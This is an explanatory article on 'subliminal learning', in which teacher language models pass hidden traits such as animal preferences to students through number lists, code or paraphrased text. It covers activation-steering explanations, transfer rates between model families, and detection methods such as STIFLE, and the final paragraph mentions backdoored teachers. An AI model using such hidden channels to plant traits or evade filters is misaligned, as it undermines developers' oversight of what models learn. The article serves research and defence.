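Transmission was strong for two of the five animals, weak for two and uncertain for owls. The researchers repeated the test for dolphins and eagles with insulting sentences about each animal. A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased claims that dolphins were bullies, and its student still came to prefer dolphins by 18.1 points. The figure for eagles was 12.8 points.

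In the earlier tests, a paraphraser rewrote another model's text to destroy a hidden message. Here the biased model did the paraphrasing, so its wording was the source of the bias. The results don't show whether an independent rewriter could remove the bias from text that a biased model wrote.

Rewriting the training text could in principle remove some of the bias. If a rewriter's wording depended only on the meaning of the text, any bias in the original wording would disappear. Choi and colleagues made the same argument about rewritten programs. Bias in the content would remain, such as a habit of choosing certain facts for a summary. A list of random numbers would be harder to clean, because the rewriter could remove the bias only by replacing the numbers.

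### One direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues propose an explanation for how numbers or code can carry a preference for cats. A model's activations at each layer correspond to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Telling the model to love cats moves this point, on average, in a particular direction. Steering, which adds the same shift to the model's activations without giving it the instruction, also makes it favour cats.

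The shift affects everything the teacher model writes, including its choice of numbers. In training, the student learns to reproduce those choices, and the easiest way seems to be to learn a similar shift. The student then also favours cats when asked about animals.

When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote number lists, its students acquired almost no preference for cats, even though the teacher still had its instruction. When they applied the shift to a teacher without the instruction, its students acquired the preference. In the students, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the preference, and adding that direction to the original model reproduced much of it.

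They then repeated all four tests with code and got the same pattern, so one direction accounts for much of the effect in code too. They also found this pattern with paraphrased instructions and answers, using a teacher model with a preference for tigers.

The explanation also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals in Qwen, students generally learned to prefer the animals that steering could make the model favour (correlation 0.75). Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn those preferences either. Zhao and Zhong found that steering with a teacher's direction also partly predicted which related traits would rise in students trained on numbers. For Python, they tested only a simpler measure, based on changes in token probabilities, which correlated more weakly with the traits that rose (0.12 to 0.44).

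Removing a single direction left some of Qwen's preference for cats, so that direction doesn't explain the whole effect. The results were also less clear after ten passes through the data than after two.

### How much the models must share

The same shift affects number choices differently in different models, which helps explain why traits rarely pass between them. When Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model towards a trait, it became worse at predicting number lists written by a Qwen model that had the trait.

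Traits also transfer between different models, but more weakly. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column covers only these successful runs, so it overstates the typical effect.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
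| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose. Prose can carry hints of meaning that any model might understand, so a filter that looks for meaning has a better chance of catching those hints.

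The method of fine-tuning also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Qwen named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time before training. This rose to 50 per cent after training with a medium-sized set of added LoRA weights, but only to about 10 per cent with the largest set. With the medium-sized set, it fell to 13 per cent when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full training in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues did find one with full training in a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary, but that model is much smaller, with 160 million parameters.

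### Finding an unknown trait

A developer who suspects a teacher model of having a harmful trait usually doesn't know which trait to test for. In October 2026, Egan and colleagues presented STIFLE, a method that doesn't require the developer to know this. The developer has the teacher write datasets for several different tasks, fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each, and compares how the weights change. The changes that come from learning each task's skills vary widely between datasets, but the teacher's trait should affect every dataset in much the same way.

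Suppose five datasets move the weights along a "skill" direction by 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 units, and along a "trait" direction by 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. The average change is ten times as large for the skill as for the trait. But the skill has a variance of 32 and the trait only 0.008. Dividing each average by its variance gives 0.31 for the skill and 125 for the trait, so the trait now stands out. STIFLE does this for all directions at once:

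û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S contains the variances and covariances of those changes across datasets, and the denominator scales the result to length one.

To find out what the direction means, the developer exaggerates the change along it and reads the model's answers. In Egan and colleagues' tests, this made the models mention the teacher's favourite animal when answering unrelated questions, such as simple sums, but exaggerating the change further produced gibberish.

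The researchers could also remove the preference by subtracting the right amount of this direction. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and applied it to a model trained on a tenth task. The preference disappeared with little or no loss of performance on the tasks they could score. They had no suitable score for code, so they couldn't check whether removing the preference made the model worse at coding.

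STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result. It can also fail if the trait varies as much between datasets as the skills do, or if the tasks themselves require the trait. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model, with small sets of LoRA weights.

A developer may also have only one trained model to examine. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues presented a "weight lens" that works from a single model's weights. It identified the trait of nearly every student they tested, including traits that didn't show up in images generated with the student's help.

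Traits that appear only in certain situations are harder for STIFLE to handle. Egan and colleagues gave the teacher the same instruction for every task, so its preference was always active. A teacher with a backdoor might behave normally until it received a particular input, so its datasets might have no consistent trait for the method to find.
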